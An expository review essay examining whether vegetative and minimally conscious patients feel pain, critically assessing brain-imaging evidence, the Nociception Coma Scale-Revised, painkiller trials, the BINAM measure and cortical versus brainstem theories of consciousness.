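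Activity without pain is common. Liang, Su and colleagues (2019), in *Spatial Patterns of Brain Activity Preferentially Reflecting Transient Pain and Stimulus Intensity*, object that painful stimuli are also salient, meaning they capture attention. A door slamming in the wind can be at least as salient as a brief pain. Two of the team, André Mouraux and Giandomenico Iannetti, had developed this objection in earlier work. Mouraux led an fMRI experiment, described in *Common brain activations for painful and non-painful aversive stimuli*, in which painful and painless stimuli activated similar regions and the signal largely followed how salient people found the stimulus. Liang and colleagues apply the objection to the claim that minimally conscious patients feel pain.

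They also cite a 2016 study by Salomons and colleagues in which the network responded to noxious stimuli in people who cannot feel pain. There is no doubt that the stimuli did not hurt, because these people can say so. In the best-known inherited form of the condition, however, a mutation stops nociceptors from signalling properly, so a response in the brain would probably come from touch fibres. Such a case shows that the network can be active without pain, but not that nociceptive signals can reach it without causing pain.

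A similar example is a 2013 study, described by Pistoia and colleagues, in which Markl's team scanned 44 vegetative patients as the patients heard other people's cries of pain. The affective regions responded in 30% of them, the same share as when the team stimulated a finger. The cries may have distressed some of these patients, but nobody had applied a noxious stimulus.

Pain also does not seem to require the affective regions. *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage* describes a man whose insula, anterior cingulate cortex and amygdala were extensively damaged on both sides. His reports, expressions, withdrawal and bodily responses all indicated normal pain, and at times excessive pain. This is a single unusual case, the damage may have been incomplete, and his brain may have reorganised, but the case is hard to reconcile with the idea that these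 regions produce the unpleasantness of pain.

### Can a scan pick out pain?

Even if the salience objection is right, the network could still contain information about pain. Liang and colleagues compared painful laser pulses with touches, sounds and lights that healthy people had rated as equally salient or intense. In a sample of 14 people, a region's average activity rarely distinguished pain from the other stimuli. In a second sample of 51, most regions responded more to pain than to an equally intense touch. The anterior cingulate cortex was the exception, although researchers often treat activity there as a sign that pain is unpleasant.

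A computer program that examined the pattern of activity across many small volumes of brain did better, distinguishing pain from the matched stimuli even in people whose data it had not been trained on. The relevant features were spread across multiple structures in the network.

This approach could in principle meet the objection but would be difficult to use in patients. The program learns where the pattern lies in healthy brains, but severe injuries destroy or displace that tissue. It also needs equally salient harmless stimuli, and matching them depends on people's ratings. Neither the PET studies nor Markl's used even a simple touch for comparison. Markl and colleagues named such a comparison as the next step.

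### Does connected activity make pain more likely?

In a second reply to the objection, Contrada and colleagues argue that widespread, integrated activity involving the insula, cingulate cortex, and frontal and parietal areas makes conscious pain more plausible, but not certain. On this view, the five minimally conscious patients in the 2008 PET study probably felt the pulses, while the isolated response in most vegetative patients is little evidence either way.

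The reply is stronger than it first appears. Because the researcher already knows that the stimulus is noxious, the brain activity only has to show that the patient is aware of it, not distinguish pain from surprise. A strong electrical pulse to a nerve usually hurts someone who is aware of it. The network also responds to a slammed door because the sound is salient, but people who hear a door slam are normally conscious of it.

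It therefore matters whether the network can respond to a salient stimulus in someone who is unconscious. All of de Tommaso's vegetative patients had local responses to the laser, which suggests that these responses can survive with very little other sign of awareness. Connectivity seems more informative. Pistoia and colleagues describe another 2013 study, which tested responses to cries of pain in six vegetative and six minimally conscious patients. Activation did not differ significantly between the groups, but connectivity across the brain was clearly greater in the minimally conscious patients.

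That supports the reply, but the patients heard cries and received no noxious stimulus, so the difference in connectivity was a sign of their level of consciousness, not of pain. Such a finding adds little in minimally conscious patients, because their behaviour has already shown that they are at least sometimes aware. It would be most valuable in vegetative patients. Zasler and colleagues note that some of these patients' responses partly overlap with those of minimally conscious patients, which may mean that they have kept some of the necessary connections.

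It is harder to justify concluding that a patient without connected activity feels nothing. For ethical reasons, researchers use stimuli milder than a kidney stone or an inflamed tooth, so a real injury might produce a response that the experiment did not. Pistoia and colleagues also raise the possibility that some patients are in pain all the time. These patients' brains would respond during rest periods too, so subtracting activity at rest from activity during stimulation would remove the activity the researchers were looking for.

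## Scores during care and after painkillers

Staff learn little about what hurts a patient from day to day by pressing a fingernail. On a ward, pain is more likely to come from stiff joints, pressure sores, healing fractures, or being handled during washing, turning and stretching. A scale that tracks pain should give higher scores when care is likely to hurt and lower scores after an effective painkiller. A scale that tracks only nociception should do the same, so this pattern would show that the scale is useful in ordinary care, but not whether it measures pain or nociception.

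### Physiotherapy in Shanghai and Liège

At a rehabilitation hospital in Shanghai, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Pain assessment during physiotherapy and noxious stimuli*, scored 93 patients on the revised scale in three conditions. These were the average totals:

| Patients | At rest | During physiotherapy | After nail pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimally conscious (60) | 0.70 | 1.55 | 4.87 |
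| Vegetative (33) | 0.64 | 1.27 | 3.48 |

Physiotherapy raised scores by less than a point, and nobody scored above 3 during it. Shen and colleagues concluded that the treatment caused little potential pain and suggested that it might even relieve pain. The low scores are reassuring, but the scale records the most marked behaviour, not how long it lasts. A dull ache throughout a 20-minute session could score lower than a sudden squeeze. The study also didn't compare physiotherapy with harmless handling, so part of the small rise may have been a response to touch.

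A smaller study in Liège, *Evaluation of the effect of analgesic treatment on signs of nociception-related behaviors* (Bonin, Binda Fossati and colleagues, 2021), had a very different result. It recruited 18 patients, most of them minimally conscious. A physiotherapist spent 15 minutes moving each patient's arms and legs, holding each joint at the limit of its range for 30 to 90 seconds. Fifteen of the 18 showed signs of potential pain, which the researchers defined as a score of at least 5, the cut-off they had derived from resting brain scans. Scores during stretching did not differ significantly from scores after nail pressure.

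The count of 15 is a little uncertain. One of the 18 had already emerged from the minimally conscious state and had no score on the scale, so the proportion is 15 of 17. The paper also divides the 15 into 11 who scored at least as high during stretching as after nail pressure and four who scored at least 5, so some of the 11 may have scored below 5.

Even so, the Liège and Shanghai results differ greatly, probably in large part because the treatments differed. The Shanghai therapists massaged muscles and moved joints partly to relieve pain, whereas the Liège physiotherapist stretched limbs to their limit. More time had also passed since the Liège patients' injuries, a median of about a year compared with four months. All 15 Liège patients with signs of potential pain had spasticity, in which a muscle contracts by reflex when someone stretches it, and 13 had severe spasticity in at least one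 joint. Shen and colleagues did not measure spasticity.

Draulans, Utens and colleagues (2026), in *Spasticity in Prolonged Disorders of Consciousness*, found spasticity in about nine in ten patients in a Dutch cohort of 126. Patients with more severe spasticity tended to score higher on the revised scale even at rest, with a correlation of 0.33 on admission and 0.54 at discharge. The study could not establish which causes which. Spastic muscles may hurt, and noxious signals from elsewhere in the body may make muscles more spastic.

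A stretched muscle could also contract by reflex, which might look like a withdrawal and raise the motor subscore without any noxious signal. The Liège results give some evidence against this. Among the ten patients who went on to the painkiller trial, only the facial subscore was significantly higher during stretching than after a touch. Bonin and colleagues suggest that stiffness limited the patients' limb movements, while tracheostomies kept six of the ten from making much sound.

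### A stimulus chosen for each patient

Stretching may provoke one patient and leave another calm, so it makes sense to test each patient with whatever seems to hurt them. In *Nociception Coma Scale—Revised with Personalized Painful Stimulus Versus Standard Stimulation*, Formisano, Aloisi and colleagues (2024) tested 61 patients from European rehabilitation centres this way, 36 of them minimally conscious and 25 vegetative. Staff and relatives noted what made each patient react as if in discomfort. The researchers then chose a stimulus that consistently produced the highest scores and that at least two people, including at least one member of staff, had reported.

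The paper lists the chosen stimuli for 48 patients. For 41 of them it was a movement, most often opening a hand. The others included pressure on a bedsore on or behind the ear and, in four patients, squeezing the nipples, which is not normally part of care. Staff used nail pressure when they found no suitable stimulus, so the remaining 13 patients presumably had the same stimulus in both tests.

The personalised stimulus raised scores by about 0.5 to 1.5 points. Some of this advantage came from how the researchers chose the stimulus. They picked it for its high scores, which can be partly due to chance. The later assessments are a fairer test because chance effects should not persist. After a month, the advantage was still significant for the total score but not for the verbal subscore. After three months it was no longer significant, but only 38 patients remained by then.

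There are also medical reasons to think the advantage could be real. Many patients scored 0 after nail pressure, and Formisano and colleagues point out that someone with reduced feeling in the hand may not react to a squeezed finger but may still react when a carer moves an injured hip. They did not compare this with a gentle touch to the same part of the body, so we cannot tell how much of the higher score came from the noxious part of the stimulus and how much from being moved.

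A one-point difference in scores can greatly change how many patients reach a cut-off. Among the 65 minimally conscious patients in the Liège records, one extra point each would have more than doubled the number who reached 5 after nail pressure, with no change in their condition. The published sensitivity and specificity of the cut-offs of 4 and 2 come from nail pressure and do not carry over to other stimuli. A ward that scores patients while opening a spastic hand would need new figures that compare those scores with scores from handling the same hand gently. The cut-off of 5 depends less on nail pressure, because the 13 low scorers it is based on had also been scored during stretching, but its published sensitivity still comes from nail pressure.

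In their 2023 review, Bonin and colleagues report that nurses who had worked with the scale found it easy to use but thought that a cut-off score underestimates how many patients are in pain. The nurses also had no patient reports to check this against, so their view is a reason for caution about cut-offs but doesn't establish how many patients in pain they miss.

### Painkillers without a placebo

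In *Is the Nociception Coma Scale-Revised a Useful Clinical Tool for Managing Pain* (2016), Chatelle, De Val and colleagues tested whether scores fall when patients receive painkillers. The 39 patients had conditions likely to be painful, such as fractures, pressure sores or spasticity. An examiner scored each patient during nursing care, once before treatment and once while the patient was receiving it. Doctors tailored the treatment to each patient. The 23 who had been taking no painkiller started one, and the other 16 had their existing treatment adjusted.

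The total and all three subscores fell. Scores on the Glasgow Coma Scale, a short rating of eye opening, speech and movement, did not change significantly. Chatelle and colleagues took this to mean that the scale could help doctors reduce pain while preserving consciousness. The lack of a significant change in Glasgow scores is also some evidence that the drugs had not simply made patients too drowsy to react, although the Glasgow scale is coarse and could miss mild sedation.

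The study had no placebo and was not blinded. An examiner who knows that a patient has just had a painkiller may score a doubtful grimace as no grimace, and a nurse may handle the patient differently. Fractures also heal, and patients may get used to a procedure they have been through before. Each of these could lower the second score even if the drug had no effect.

### Painkillers against a placebo

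The Liège trial ruled out most of these explanations. Ten of the 15 patients with signs of potential pain took part, and the other five dropped out because of scheduling conflicts. Each patient received an extra painkiller on one day and a capsule of folic acid on the other, in random order, at least half an hour before the assessment. Neither the patients nor the examiners knew which was which.

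The painkiller did not lower scores compared with the placebo, either after nail pressure or during stretching. During stretching, two patients scored lower on the painkiller, four scored higher, and the other four presumably scored the same.

With ten patients, the trial could have detected only a large and consistent effect. Six patients' scores changed, and all six would have had to fall to reach significance on a simple sign test, which counts only the direction of each change. Five falls out of six would have given a p-value of about 0.22. A fall in two patients out of ten is compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 56%. The researchers also used a test meant for separate groups, which gives up the main advantage of a crossover trial, that each patient serves as their own comparison.

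The drugs were mild as well. The researchers followed the World Health Organization's pain ladder, which runs from non-opioids such as paracetamol through weak opioids to strong ones, and they planned to go one step above each patient's usual treatment. Their table of patients gives these single doses:

| Extra painkiller | Patients | Usual painkillers |
|---|---|---|
| Paracetamol, 1 g | 5 | None |
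| Tramadol, 50 mg | 2 | Paracetamol in one, tramadol in the other |
| Tramadol, 100 mg | 1 | Paracetamol and tramadol |
| Oxycodone, 5 mg | 1 | Morphine, with the sedative midazolam |
| Oxycodone, 10 mg | 1 | Fentanyl and paracetamol |

Half the patients received only paracetamol, a mild painkiller for having a severely spastic arm stretched to its limit. Two patients who already took tramadol got more tramadol instead of the planned strong opioid. The two who did get oxycodone were already on strong opioids, so a small extra dose may have made little difference. The minimum wait of half an hour was also short for some of these drugs. Tramadol taken by mouth usually reaches its highest level in the blood after about two hours, though the actual wait may have been longer than the minimum.

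Spasticity could have hidden an effect of the painkiller in two ways. First, paracetamol does not relax spastic muscles, so the spasticity would have remained. Second, the physiotherapist moved each joint as far as it would go and held it there for a time that depended partly on the patient's discomfort. If a painkiller let an arm extend further, the physiotherapist would have stretched it further, and the score could have stayed the same even though the original stretch now hurt less. Bonin and colleagues list possible changes in range of movement among their limitations.

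They conclude that either the drugs were too weak or the scale is too insensitive to register their effect. Either could be true, and the trial's results don't show which. The trial still weakens the case for using the scale to adjust doses, because the only supporting evidence from this scale is the unblinded 2016 study. That study was also more likely to find an effect, because its patients were in intensive care and had treatment tailored to them, while the trial gave one fixed dose to people with long-standing injuries. A blinded trial in which doctors raise the dose until it works, as Bonin and colleagues recommend, would be a much better test.

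### What a fall in score would prove

Contrada and colleagues recommend scoring patients before and after a painkiller as a "therapeutic trial", which they consider especially useful for telling behaviour driven by nociception from general arousal or a reaction to the surroundings. That is a sound use of the method. But if patients stop grimacing and pulling away after an opioid, this doesn't establish that they had felt pain, because opioids also act on the spinal cord.

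Sandrini, Salvadori and colleagues (1986), in *Dermorphin inhibits spinal nociceptive flexion reflex in humans*, gave volunteers an infusion of dermorphin, an opioid-like substance from the skin of certain frogs. Afterwards, the leg withdrew only in response to a stronger stimulus. The same happened in a person with a complete spinal cord injury, who felt no pain in the leg. This is a single case with an unusual drug, but animal experiments gave similar results. In *The effects of sham and full spinalization*, cutting the cord off from the brain did not reduce morphine's ability to suppress spinal reflexes, which suggests that most of the effect arises in the cord itself. Fentanyl became two to four times less potent, however, so some opioids rely partly on the brain.

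The more elaborate behaviours on the scale raise the same difficulty at a slightly higher level of the nervous system. In the formalin test, researchers inject an irritant under an animal's skin and watch its behaviour over the following minutes. *Neural mechanisms of pain and opioid analgesia in the formalin test* (1992), a McGill University thesis, used cuts at successive levels of the nervous system to show that the brainstem and spinal cord can produce the whole behavioural response without the rest of the brain. If human grimacing and crying can also arise below the cortex, as they seem to in infants with anencephaly, a drug could reduce them by acting only below the cortex.

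Opioids can reduce felt pain as well as reflexes. In *Analgesia mediated by a direct spinal action of narcotics* (1976), researchers delivered opioids only to the fluid around rats' spinal cords. The drugs blocked reflexes and also a learned response to painful stimuli, which a reflex circuit in the cord could not produce by itself. An opioid in the cord weakens both the reflex and the signal to the brain. Patients would therefore be expected to react less after an opioid whether or not they feel pain, so a weaker reaction does not help to show which patients feel it.

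The size of a drop in a patient's motor subscore would also be a poor guide to what had happened in the cortex, let alone to what the patient had felt. *Cortical and spinal assessment* describes a comparison of morphine with placebo in people whose brain waves were recorded during painful cold. Morphine reduced their withdrawal reflexes and changed their brain waves, but the people with the largest drop in the reflex were not those with the largest change in brain waves.

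Local anaesthetic illustrates the same point more simply than opioids. If a doctor numbs a finger, pressing its nail will no longer make the hand withdraw. This would be true of a healthy person, and also of someone whose spinal injury had cut off all feeling from the hand but spared the reflex. The effect of the anaesthetic shows that the withdrawal depended on signals from the nail, but not whether those signals ever led to pain.

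A fall in the score after a painkiller can therefore show that a behaviour depended on nociception, provided that the drug did not merely make the patient drowsy. A patient may groan because of a fracture, a noisy room or general agitation, and if a modest dose of paracetamol stops the groaning, the staff have reason to look for an injury. If the groaning continues, that is weaker evidence that it has some other cause, because the dose may have been too small or the pain may be of a kind that the drug does not treat, such as pain from damaged nerves.

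### A scale for nociception alone

One response to these difficulties is to stop using a single score for both nociception and pain. The Brain Injury Nociception Assessment Measure (BINAM) is an attempt to measure nociception independently of the level of consciousness. Whyte, Poulsen and colleagues (2020) introduced it in *Development of a Measure of Nociception for Patients with Severe Brain Injury*. John Whyte also co-wrote the 2012 paper on the revised Nociception Coma Scale.

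According to *Brain Injury Nociception Assessment Measure*, a page by MossRehab, the American rehabilitation centre that helped to develop the measure, unconscious patients cannot show some of the behaviours on the revised scale, so staff need to know a patient's level of consciousness to interpret the score. This is a particular problem soon after an injury, when consciousness may change from day to day and a patient may gain points just by waking up. Zasler and colleagues write that the revised scale may be less sensitive in vegetative patients, who can show fewer behaviours.

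The developers began with 15 items and avoided any that seemed to need conscious processing. They rated patients with traumatic brain injuries who could not communicate, during four activities that they expected to vary in discomfort. They repeated this on a second day and gave paracetamol on one of the two days, chosen at random.

The developers used Rasch analysis to select the items. This tests whether a set of items measures a single quantity. In its simplest form, the model is ln[*p* / (1 − *p*)] = *θ* − *b*, where *p* is the probability that a patient shows a certain behaviour, *θ* is the patient's level of the quantity, and *b* is the level at which the behaviour is as likely as not. If the observations fit the model, the total can be converted into units of equal size, unlike the points of the Nociception Coma Scale, which are only ordinal. The developers dropped five items that fitted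 poorly. The remaining ten cover bodily signs such as heart rate, blood pressure, pupil size and skin colour, along with facial expression, posture, simple vocal sounds and movements without an evident goal, but not localisation or intelligible words.

BINAM scores rose during the more uncomfortable activities, fell with paracetamol, and were largely unrelated to how conscious or agitated the patients were. In the Liège trial, by contrast, half the patients received paracetamol with no visible effect on their revised-scale scores. BINAM may be more sensitive, or paracetamol may work better for recent injuries than for the pain of fully stretching a spastic arm. To find out, researchers would need to use both scales on the same patients.

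BINAM relies partly on bodily signs, which the Nociception Coma Scale's developers distrusted because a harmless stimulus can change them too. Contrada and colleagues warn that heart rate and blood pressure may be unavailable or unreliable in restless or unstable patients, and that damage to eye control makes the scale less useful. MossRehab calls for independent replication in new patients. BINAM's developers selected the items and reported how well they fitted in the same study, so the fit may be worse elsewhere.

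If the measure works as intended, a conscious patient and an unconscious one with the same broken leg should get about the same score. This would make it a better guide to the injury than the Nociception Coma Scale, but staff would need separate evidence about consciousness to tell which patient is in pain.

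## Whether a high score shows that pain is felt

A score that falls after a painkiller can show that a behaviour depended on nociception. Concluding that a high-scoring patient is in pain takes a longer argument. *Mindsight*, the 2012 review by members of the Liège group, drew that conclusion for scores of 4 or more on the revised scale and described such patients as "likely to feel pain". The reviewers also granted that nobody can prove that a behaviour or a brain response corresponds to an experience. They did not set out the steps in between, but the argument has to run roughly like this:

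1. The patient scores high after a noxious stimulus.
2. Reflexes alone do not produce such a score.
3. The processing that goes beyond reflex is conscious.
4. The conscious state is unpleasant.

If all four claims are true, the patient feels pain. An examiner can check the first at the bedside, but the other three are harder to establish. If each of those three had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all three are true would be only about half (0.8³ ≈ 0.51).

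The inference from a high score to felt pain can be faulty even when the patient is in pain. For instance, the grimace may be a reflex that occurs alongside the pain but is not caused by it. A weak step in the inference therefore makes the score poorer evidence of pain, but it does not show that the patient feels none.

### Crying and grimacing with little cortex

Bonin and colleagues say the scale separates reflexes, such as groaning, from higher-level behaviour, in which they include localisation, intelligible words and crying. The Coma Recovery Scale-Revised treats localisation and intelligible words as signs of consciousness, but not crying.

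Children with hydranencephaly provide some evidence on whether crying needs the cortex. These children lose most of their cortex before birth, often because of a stroke in the womb, and fluid fills the space. Aleman and Merker (2014), in *Consciousness without cortex*, surveyed 108 people who cared for such children. Of the 92 who answered a question about pain, 96% thought their child felt it. Eighty-five described how the child showed pain, and 70 of them mentioned crying, from whimpering to screaming. A few mentioned grimacing, wincing or body stiffening.

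Nobody scored these children on the Nociception Coma Scale. But a patient who cried and stiffened into an abnormal posture would get 4 points on the revised scale, or 5 or 6 if the examiner also scored the sound, which is enough to reach any of the proposed cut-offs.

The survey is limited because the carers came from an online support group and a related website, and were describing children they loved. Aleman and Merker reply that the answers do not look inflated. When asked whether they had ever seen the child turn to, touch or rub a part of the body that hurt, 91% of carers said no, although one vague gesture would have justified a yes. This result also matters for the scale, because it suggests that localising pain needs more cortex than crying does. However, the children's severe motor disabilities could partly explain why so few were seen to localise pain, since most of them do not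 reach for objects either.

Most of the children also have some cortex left, which might help to produce the crying. *Consciousness without a cerebral cortex* (Merker, 2007) describes an older case that avoids this problem. In the 1920s, the neurologist Eduard Gamper filmed a girl who could smile. She had no brain tissue above the thalamus, as an examination after her death revealed, and her thalamus did not work. If the lower brain can organise a smile, it can probably organise other facial expressions, including those of crying.

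An adult who loses the use of the cortex may keep less of this behaviour because, as Merker points out, massive cortical damage in adults also disrupts parts of the brainstem that had always worked with input from the cortex. In the 2018 study by Chatelle and colleagues, about six of the 28 vegetative patients grimaced or cried after a noxious stimulus. So some adults evidently keep the behaviour, or else have more working cortex than their diagnosis suggests.

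Whether this refutes the claim that reflexes cannot produce a high score depends on what "reflex" means. If it means any response that the brain can produce without the cortex, crying is probably a reflex and the claim is false. But a reflex in this sense might still come with an experience if the brainstem can support one.

If reflexes are unconscious by definition, the survey does not refute the claim, because Aleman and Merker believe that the children are conscious. But under that definition, an examiner must already know that the patient is conscious to know that a cry is more than a reflex, and the score was supposed to help show that the patient is conscious.

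### Where feeling might arise

Merker's theory places the basis of consciousness in the upper brainstem, between the roof of the midbrain and the base of the region just above it. An animal has to combine information about its surroundings, its possible actions and its current needs. The cortex processes a vast amount of information in parallel, but a body can do only one or two things at once, so something has to reduce that information to a single sequence. Merker argues that the upper brainstem does this and that consciousness depends on the process. In his view, the cortex adds much of the detail to what people experience but is not necessary for experiencing something.

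He builds on the work of Wilder Penfield and Herbert Jasper, who reported on 750 operations for epilepsy in 1954. Their patients were awake under local anaesthetic, and removing even large pieces of cortex never made them lose consciousness. But each patient still had plenty of cortex left, so the operations show only that a person can stay conscious without any one of the removed pieces, not without all of them. Penfield and Jasper themselves denied that the brainstem system works independently of the cortex.

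The children with hydranencephaly are more direct evidence. Merker spent a week with five of their families and found the children alert and responsive, and four such children who had earlier been examined neurologically at home were all judged conscious. Aleman and Merker argue against the suggestion that the leftover cortex is responsible for this. If it were, the children should see better than they hear, because the leftover cortex usually includes some visual cortex and almost never the auditory cortex. Yet 93% of carers said that their child could hear, and only 31% said without qualification that their child could see.

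That is a good argument about hearing, but it is less conclusive about feeling, because the leftover tissue might contribute to experience without contributing much to any one sense.

Jaak Panksepp, a neuroscientist who studied emotion in animals, also placed the origin of feeling below the cortex. In 2012 he and the neuropsychologist Mark Solms published *The “Id” Knows More than the “Ego” Admits*, which rejects the cortex-centred view. They describe a man who had lost the insula on both sides of his brain to a viral infection but could still talk lucidly and wittily about his own mind. They concede that his case refutes only the theory that the sense of self depends on the insula. As evidence about the rest of the cortex, they cite animals, which keep much of their emotional behaviour after surgeons remove the cortex. *When does consciousness arise?*, published in 2026, extends a similar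 model to newborns and to patients with disorders of consciousness.

Critics accept much of the behavioural evidence but dispute what it shows. Coenen (2007) replied to Merker that the midbrain is crucial for being awake, but that experience and perception seem to need the thalamus and cortex. *Neural Design Principles for Subjective Experience* presents it as the consensus in neuroscience that the cortex is necessary for subjective experience, and calls some arguments for subcortical feeling "overreaching". Contrada and colleagues, also critics, treat integrated brain activity as a sign of conscious pain and hold that nociception can continue without pain when an injury has destroyed the capacity for such integration.

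Theories of both kinds have to explain the same responses on the scale:

| Response | If pain needs an integrated cortex | If the upper brainstem is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Flexion withdrawal | Little evidence of pain, because the spinal cord can produce it | Little evidence, for the same reason |
| Grimacing or crying | Weak evidence, because the brainstem may produce it alone | Fairly strong evidence |
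| Localisation | Good evidence that the patient is conscious | Good evidence, but its absence means little |

A patient whose scan shows very low metabolism throughout the cortex might still cry, groan and pull the hand away, scoring 6. More accurate scoring would not settle disagreement about whether this patient is in pain. Someone who accepts the cortical theory will conclude that a score of 6 is possible without pain and may raise the cut-off, while someone who accepts the brainstem theory will conclude that the patient is probably in pain.

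*Phenomenal Consciousness without Cerebral Cortex?*, a post on a philosophy blog, accepts that children with hydranencephaly wake, sleep and express preferences, but says it is hard to tell whether they have experiences, because they cannot report any. The post suggests another test, which is to check whether their sleep has phases like other people's dreaming and non-dreaming phases. The brainstem generates the main signs of the dreaming phase, so these could appear in a child who was not dreaming, and finding them would not establish that the child has experiences.

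The cortical view has more support, and the brainstem view is weaker when applied to adults. Aleman and Merker suggest that a brainstem may be especially able to support consciousness alone if it matured without receiving signals from a cortex. Even if they are right about the children, an adult brainstem that has suddenly lost its cortex might not be able to do this. Still, the brainstem view is too plausible for a clinician to ignore, and anyone who gives it a 10% chance should not be almost certain that a crying patient feels nothing.

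### Pain that does not bother the person

Even someone who responds consciously to a noxious stimulus may not find it unpleasant. In pain asymbolia, a rare result of brain damage, people recognise a stimulus as painful but do not mind it, and some smile or laugh when tested. Berthier, Starkstein and Leiguarda described six such patients in *Asymbolia for Pain* (1988), all with damage to the insula.

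Philosophers disagree about what these people have lost. Nikola Grahek, in *Feeling Pain and Being in Pain*, concluded that they feel pain without being in pain. Colin Klein, in *What Pain Asymbolia Really Shows* (2015), argued that they have stopped caring about their bodies in the usual way, which would also explain why threatening gestures leave them unmoved. The IASP definition makes unpleasantness part of pain, so by that definition they are not in pain.

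Milder evidence of the same separation comes from healthy people. Bonin and colleagues report that suggestions of pain relief under hypnosis can change how unpleasant a stimulus feels, as activity in the anterior cingulate cortex falls.

People with asymbolia typically neither pull away nor grimace, so they would get few points for the responses most easily explained as reflexes. They could still score 6 on the revised scale by touching the squeezed finger with the other hand and saying a few words. Asymbolia is therefore a reason to doubt that localisation and speech show distress, although these are the scale's best signs of consciousness. It gives little reason to doubt that crying and grimacing show distress in a conscious patient, but the main doubt about those responses is whether the patient is conscious.

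A patient who localises the stimulus and cries also scores 6. This is a more convincing case of felt pain than the person with asymbolia or the patient who cries, groans and withdraws, because localising the stimulus suggests that the patient is conscious, and crying suggests that the experience is unpleasant.

Of the three doubtful claims, the one about unpleasantness is probably the safest, because nearly everyone who is conscious of a hard squeeze on a fingernail dislikes it. The claim is less safe for patients with damage to the insula or the cingulate cortex, but such damage does not always remove the unpleasantness. The man described earlier had extensive damage to both regions and still found pain unpleasant.

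### One movement, two scales

Minimally conscious patients score higher than vegetative ones, but this is limited evidence that high scores reflect conscious processing. The difference follows partly from the definitions, because localising a painful stimulus earns the maximum score on the motor subscale and also rules out a vegetative diagnosis.

In the 2018 study, the motor subscores of the two scales had a correlation of 0.98. The same examiner squeezed a finger or toe and scored the response on both scales, choosing from the same four descriptions, so the scores could hardly have differed. Chatelle and colleagues list the overlap between the items and the lack of blinding among the study's limitations. They had expected the Nociception Coma Scale to be more sensitive to nociception than the Coma Recovery Scale-Revised, but their results did not support this.

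The totals of the two scales are much less alike, with a rank correlation of 0.41, so each accounts for only about a sixth of the variation in the other's rankings. The facial items are not part of the overlap between the scales. The facial subscore had a correlation of 0.34 with the Coma Recovery Scale-Revised total across all 85 patients. The correlation was 0.15 among the minimally conscious patients alone and 0.19 among the vegetative patients alone, and neither was significant.

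Grimacing and crying were more common in the more conscious group, but within each group they were a poor guide to how conscious a patient was. These responses may have depended more on how much the squeeze hurt, or on facial reflexes that vary from one injury to another. The groups were also too small to rule out a moderate correlation with consciousness.

Chatelle and colleagues acknowledge "a certain circularity" but doubt that a better scale could remove it. They argue that vegetative and minimally conscious patients probably differ in how they experience pain, so a pain scale should give different results in the two groups. This argument has some merit, because pain requires consciousness and a pain score wholly unrelated to consciousness in these patients would be suspicious.

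The reply explains why the correlation is compatible with the scale measuring pain. But the correlation isn't evidence that the scale measures pain, because a scale that measured only consciousness would produce the same pattern. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to compare patients who are equally conscious but feel different amounts of pain. They could start with people who have just regained the ability to communicate, and check whether those who report more pain also score higher.

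### Scores before recovery

If the score partly reflects returning consciousness, it might be high before a patient recovers enough for a new diagnosis. Cortese and colleagues tested this in the 43 vegetative patients they followed in Crotone, Italy, most of whom had been injured five or six weeks earlier. Two examiners took turns scoring each patient weekly on the Coma Recovery Scale-Revised and both versions of the Nociception Coma Scale, without knowing the previous scores. During the study, 17 patients became minimally conscious.

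According to Cortese and colleagues, the scores of 13 of the 17 patients changed significantly before the new diagnosis. But the individual results show that although 13 patients scored at least 5 on the original scale in the week before that diagnosis, five of them had scored 5 from the beginning. Only eight of the 17 had a rising score. The study is therefore better evidence that a high score precedes recovery than that a change in score does.

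The researchers tried to predict who would recover from the previous week's score, once with a simple cut-off and once with a statistical model called logistic regression, which converts each score into a probability:

| Prediction | Correct among the 17 who recovered | Correct among the 26 who did not |
|---|---|---|
| Original scale, cut-off of 5 | 13 | 22 |
| Revised scale, cut-off of 3 | 14 | 16 |
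| Original scale, regression | 13 | 24 |
| Revised scale, regression | 8 | 25 |

The regression's sensitivity, calculated from the counts in the table, is 76% for the original scale and 47% for the revised one. The abstract gives 87% and 89%, but those figures are the share of predicted recoveries that occurred (13 of 15 and 8 of 9).

The original scale made more correct predictions overall with both methods. It also made 12 correct predictions against nine when the researchers fitted the model to 28 patients and tested it on the other 15. The difference between the scales was not statistically significant, so it may be due to chance. Cortese and colleagues attribute the difference to the visual items, because looking at things is often among the first signs of returning consciousness.

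If they are right, the items that helped most to predict recovery are the ones Chatelle and colleagues dropped in 2012 because they were of little use for telling a noxious stimulus from a touch. This makes sense if the score reflected the return of consciousness, and it gives no reason to think that the patients who recovered had been feeling more pain.

Some of the predictions may also be late diagnoses. According to their published scores, three of the 17 patients could already fixate on an object or follow one with their eyes at the first examination, which normally means that a patient is minimally conscious. Two others localised the stimulus, which is also a sign of consciousness, on the Nociception Coma Scale before their new diagnosis, but were scored as only withdrawing from it on the Coma Recovery Scale-Revised that week.

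The patients who recovered had also been injured more recently, on average about 34 days before the study, compared with 43 for the rest. None of the seven cardiac arrest patients recovered. Neither the time since injury nor its cause improved the model significantly, but a study this small could easily miss their effects. Cortese and colleagues cite a 2018 pilot study in which the first score on the revised scale was unrelated to whether vegetative patients had improved six months later.

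### How much a grimace adds

In the 2018 study, 58% of the minimally conscious patients grimaced or cried after a noxious stimulus, compared with 22% of the vegetative patients. These responses were therefore about 2.6 times as common in the minimally conscious group, and this figure is the likelihood ratio.

Suppose a doctor thinks a patient has a 20% chance of being minimally conscious, which is odds of 1 to 4. The patient then grimaces when someone squeezes a finger. Multiplying the odds by 2.6 gives 2.6 to 4, or a probability of about 40%, so the patient is still more likely to be vegetative.

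The ratio of 2.6 is uncertain because it depends on only six vegetative patients who grimaced or cried. The true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.3 to 5.7, which would put the final probability between 24% and 59%. Tracheostomies may also have exaggerated the difference between the groups, because 64% of the vegetative patients and 40% of the minimally conscious ones had the type of tube associated with lower facial subscores. However, each diagnosis came from a single examination, and if some of the patients who seemed vegetative were in fact minimally conscious, the real difference is probably larger.

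All of this concerns the diagnosis. To treat the grimace as evidence of pain, the doctor would need to know how often patients grimace when they feel pain and how often when they do not. Nobody has these figures. The ratio of 2.6 could replace them if every minimally conscious patient felt pain from the squeeze and no vegetative patient did, but it is in doubt whether vegetative patients can feel pain.

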